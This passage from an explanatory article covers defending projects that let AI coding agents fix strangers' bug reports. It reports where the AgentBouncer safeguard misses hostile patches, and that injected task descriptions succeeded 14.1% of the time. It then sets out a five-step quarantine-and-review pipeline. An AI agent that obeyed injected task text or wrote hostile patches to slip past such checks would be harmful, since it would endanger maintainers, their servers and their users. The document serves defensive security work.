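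The same gap makes AgentBouncer a poor defence against hostile patches. For an agent that has to fix downloads, a request to change `downloads.py` is both necessary and harmless to the machine. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that the system may miss an attack that takes effect later, such as code that a CI job will run. They aimed to protect the machine and its data, not to judge code quality.

The model's decisions also depend on the task description, which in a quarantined design comes from a stranger. The two routes that added text to this description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the other two. A project that uses AgentBouncer for strangers' bug reports should probably expect a rate closer to 14.1%.

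Fixed rules make more sense for testing a finished patch than for writing one. In the experiment, they prevented every attack but also stopped the agent from writing its fix, because nobody can predict all the files an agent will need. A test run is much more predictable because the maintainers know which commands it uses and where it writes temporary files, and most tests need no internet access. Joos and Pradel also suggest that fixed rules may be enough for tasks that follow a known pattern.

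### An order of operations

A project can combine these precautions in five steps, ordered so that each step limits what hostile code can reach before the next one begins.

1. **Test in quarantine.** The quarantined model tries out its fix on a disposable machine with no secrets. The test results help it discard failed attempts, but an attacker who controls the model can fake them. The system keeps only the patch and destroys the machine, including its caches and any compiled programs. NVIDIA recommends short-lived sandboxes for a related reason, since old ones accumulate secrets and code that an attacker could use.

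2. **Check the patch.** Cheap mechanical checks come first, so that oversized patches and forbidden files never reach a reviewer. Static analysis and model review follow, and either can reject the patch. If the patch changes sensitive code, a maintainer reads it. None of these checks needs to run the patch.

3. **Apply it to a separate branch.** The applier starts from a fresh copy of the repository. It then compares the resulting files with those that the reviewers approved. If the main branch has changed in the meantime and the result is different, the patch goes back to the second step.

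4. **Rebuild from a clean state.** A new machine builds the branch and runs the maintainers' own copies of the tests, including one that requests a file outside the download folder. This machine has no secrets and uses no cache that a less trusted job could have changed. Since the patch's code runs here, the maintainers should look at the results from outside the machine where possible, for example by sending requests to the application and checking its answers. They merge the branch only if it passes.

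5. **Release credentials last.** After the merge, another clean machine builds the final package, still without the release credentials. A separate job receives the finished package, signs it and publishes it. This job never runs the project's build scripts or tests, so hostile code in them has no opportunity to read the publishing key. NVIDIA recommends giving each task only the credentials it needs, preferably as tokens that expire quickly.

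The clean builds repeat work that the quarantined model has already done. For a small web application this might take a few minutes, but for a large project it could add noticeably to the time each fix takes. A project could save some of that time with a cache that only trusted jobs can write to.

The download application also needs its own credentials when it goes into service. If the hostile patch has passed every check, strangers can then use it to read the server's files. The maintainers can limit the damage by running the application under an account that can open only the program's own files and the download folder, and by keeping the application's passwords out of any file that account can read.
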